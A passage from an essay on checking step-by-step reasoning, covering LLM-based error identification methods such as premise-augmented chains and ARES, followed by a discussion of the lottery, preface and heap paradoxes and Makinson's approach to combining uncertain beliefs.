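Some tools for checking AI reasoning show a model only part of the argument. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025), a language model first identifies each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. A model then judges whether the step is consistent with those premises alone. On maths problems, this made error identification 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that similarly instructs GPT-5 to find the premises of each step.

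This method suits maths, where each step should follow strictly and irrelevant text can only distract the model. It could do harm where steps are only likely. For example, "Pip can fly" relies on "Pip is a bird", not "Pip is a penguin", so a search for the smallest set of premises would leave out the one fact that shows the step is wrong.

You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, keep more of the context. Their system, ARES, uses a language model to estimate how likely earlier claims are to entail the next one. In their example, Sarah puts on running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk at sunset, and the model might give an 85% chance that she is going for an evening run. Because earlier claims may themselves be doubtful, ARES repeats the check many times, including each earlier step only as often as its own support justifies, and averages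 the results. If each of ten steps scored 95% when all the earlier steps were included and 0% when any was missing, the tenth would average about 60%, the same figure as before.

On long artificial chains, ARES had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 90.3%, a gain of 27.6 points. On PRMBench, another test of finding errors in reasoning, it did no better than a model that judged the whole solution at once. With GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 64.0% and the simpler method scored 64.3%. With Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, the simpler method was ahead by about four points. ARES's extra work seems to help most when an early mistake affects many later steps.

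Someone who checks only whether each step follows will also miss a false premise from an earlier step. In an example from *THOR* (2026), an AI system mistakes Peter Jackson, who directed the films of *The Hobbit*, for the book's author, and then looks up where Jackson went to university. The search is sensible if Jackson is the right person. Mukherjee and colleagues call a sound step with a faulty premise an accumulation error. They find such errors by tracing which steps depend on which, and a person can do the same by recording the premises of each step she accepts.

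### The lottery and the preface

Someone who accepts every step of an argument but doubts its conclusion may seem inconsistent. Since Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox in 1959, philosophers have discussed whether this can be reasonable. In the paradox, as in the earlier raffle example, the odds seem to justify believing that any given ticket will lose, although one ticket must win.

The lottery is an extreme case of Adams's limit. With a million tickets, each premise that a particular ticket will lose has an uncertainty of one in a million. These uncertainties add up to 1, and the conclusion that every ticket will lose is certainly false. Adams and Levine point out that the paradox depends on many premises. A valid argument with only a few premises, all nearly certain, can't have a very doubtful conclusion.

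In the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, an author believes every statement in her book but writes in the preface that some errors must remain. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems reasonable. Someone who has carefully checked a 300-step argument is in a similar position. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 300 are right is about 5%.

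Kyburg rejected the rule that justified beliefs can always be combined, and called insisting on it everywhere "conjunctivitis". In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) agrees that the rule is unreliable, but thinks that abandoning it would lose too many useful conclusions. He proposes using it sparingly and keeping track of how much certainty is lost. When two conclusions are combined, the uncertainty of the result is at most the sum of their uncertainties. By contrast, adding a condition can reduce a conclusion's probability from nearly 1 to 0 in one step, as when we conclude that a bird flies and then learn that it is a penguin.

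Lissia writes in *Cut-off points for the rational believer* that the most common reply is to deny that high probability is enough for belief. Martin Smith, whose argument about Harry's lottery ticket appeared earlier, takes this view. It is a plausible answer to the lottery, where the only evidence is the odds. Schechter argues that it doesn't help with the preface, because the author has ordinary good reasons for each statement and not just odds.

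Lissia also compares the lottery to the ancient puzzle about heaps, which looks even more like a step-by-step argument. Zero grains of sand are not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. A checker could find each of 1,000 such steps nearly certain and end up accepting that 1,000 grains are not a heap. If the checker wants to keep the rule about combining beliefs, she has to withhold belief from at least one step, and it is hard to see which one.

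Other philosophers avoid the paradoxes by requiring certainty for belief, but Kyburg objected that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. Hannes Leitgeb tries to keep both the rule about combining beliefs and the link between belief and high probability by making belief depend on context.

Makinson's proposal is the most useful for someone checking an argument, because it gives her a way to handle the doubts that remain after each step. She can accept a step as likely, estimate its probability given all the earlier steps, and multiply the probabilities as she goes. If each of the four steps that matter in the solvent argument is 90% likely given the earlier ones, she can accept all four and still conclude only that the probability that the plant contaminated the wells is at least about 66%.
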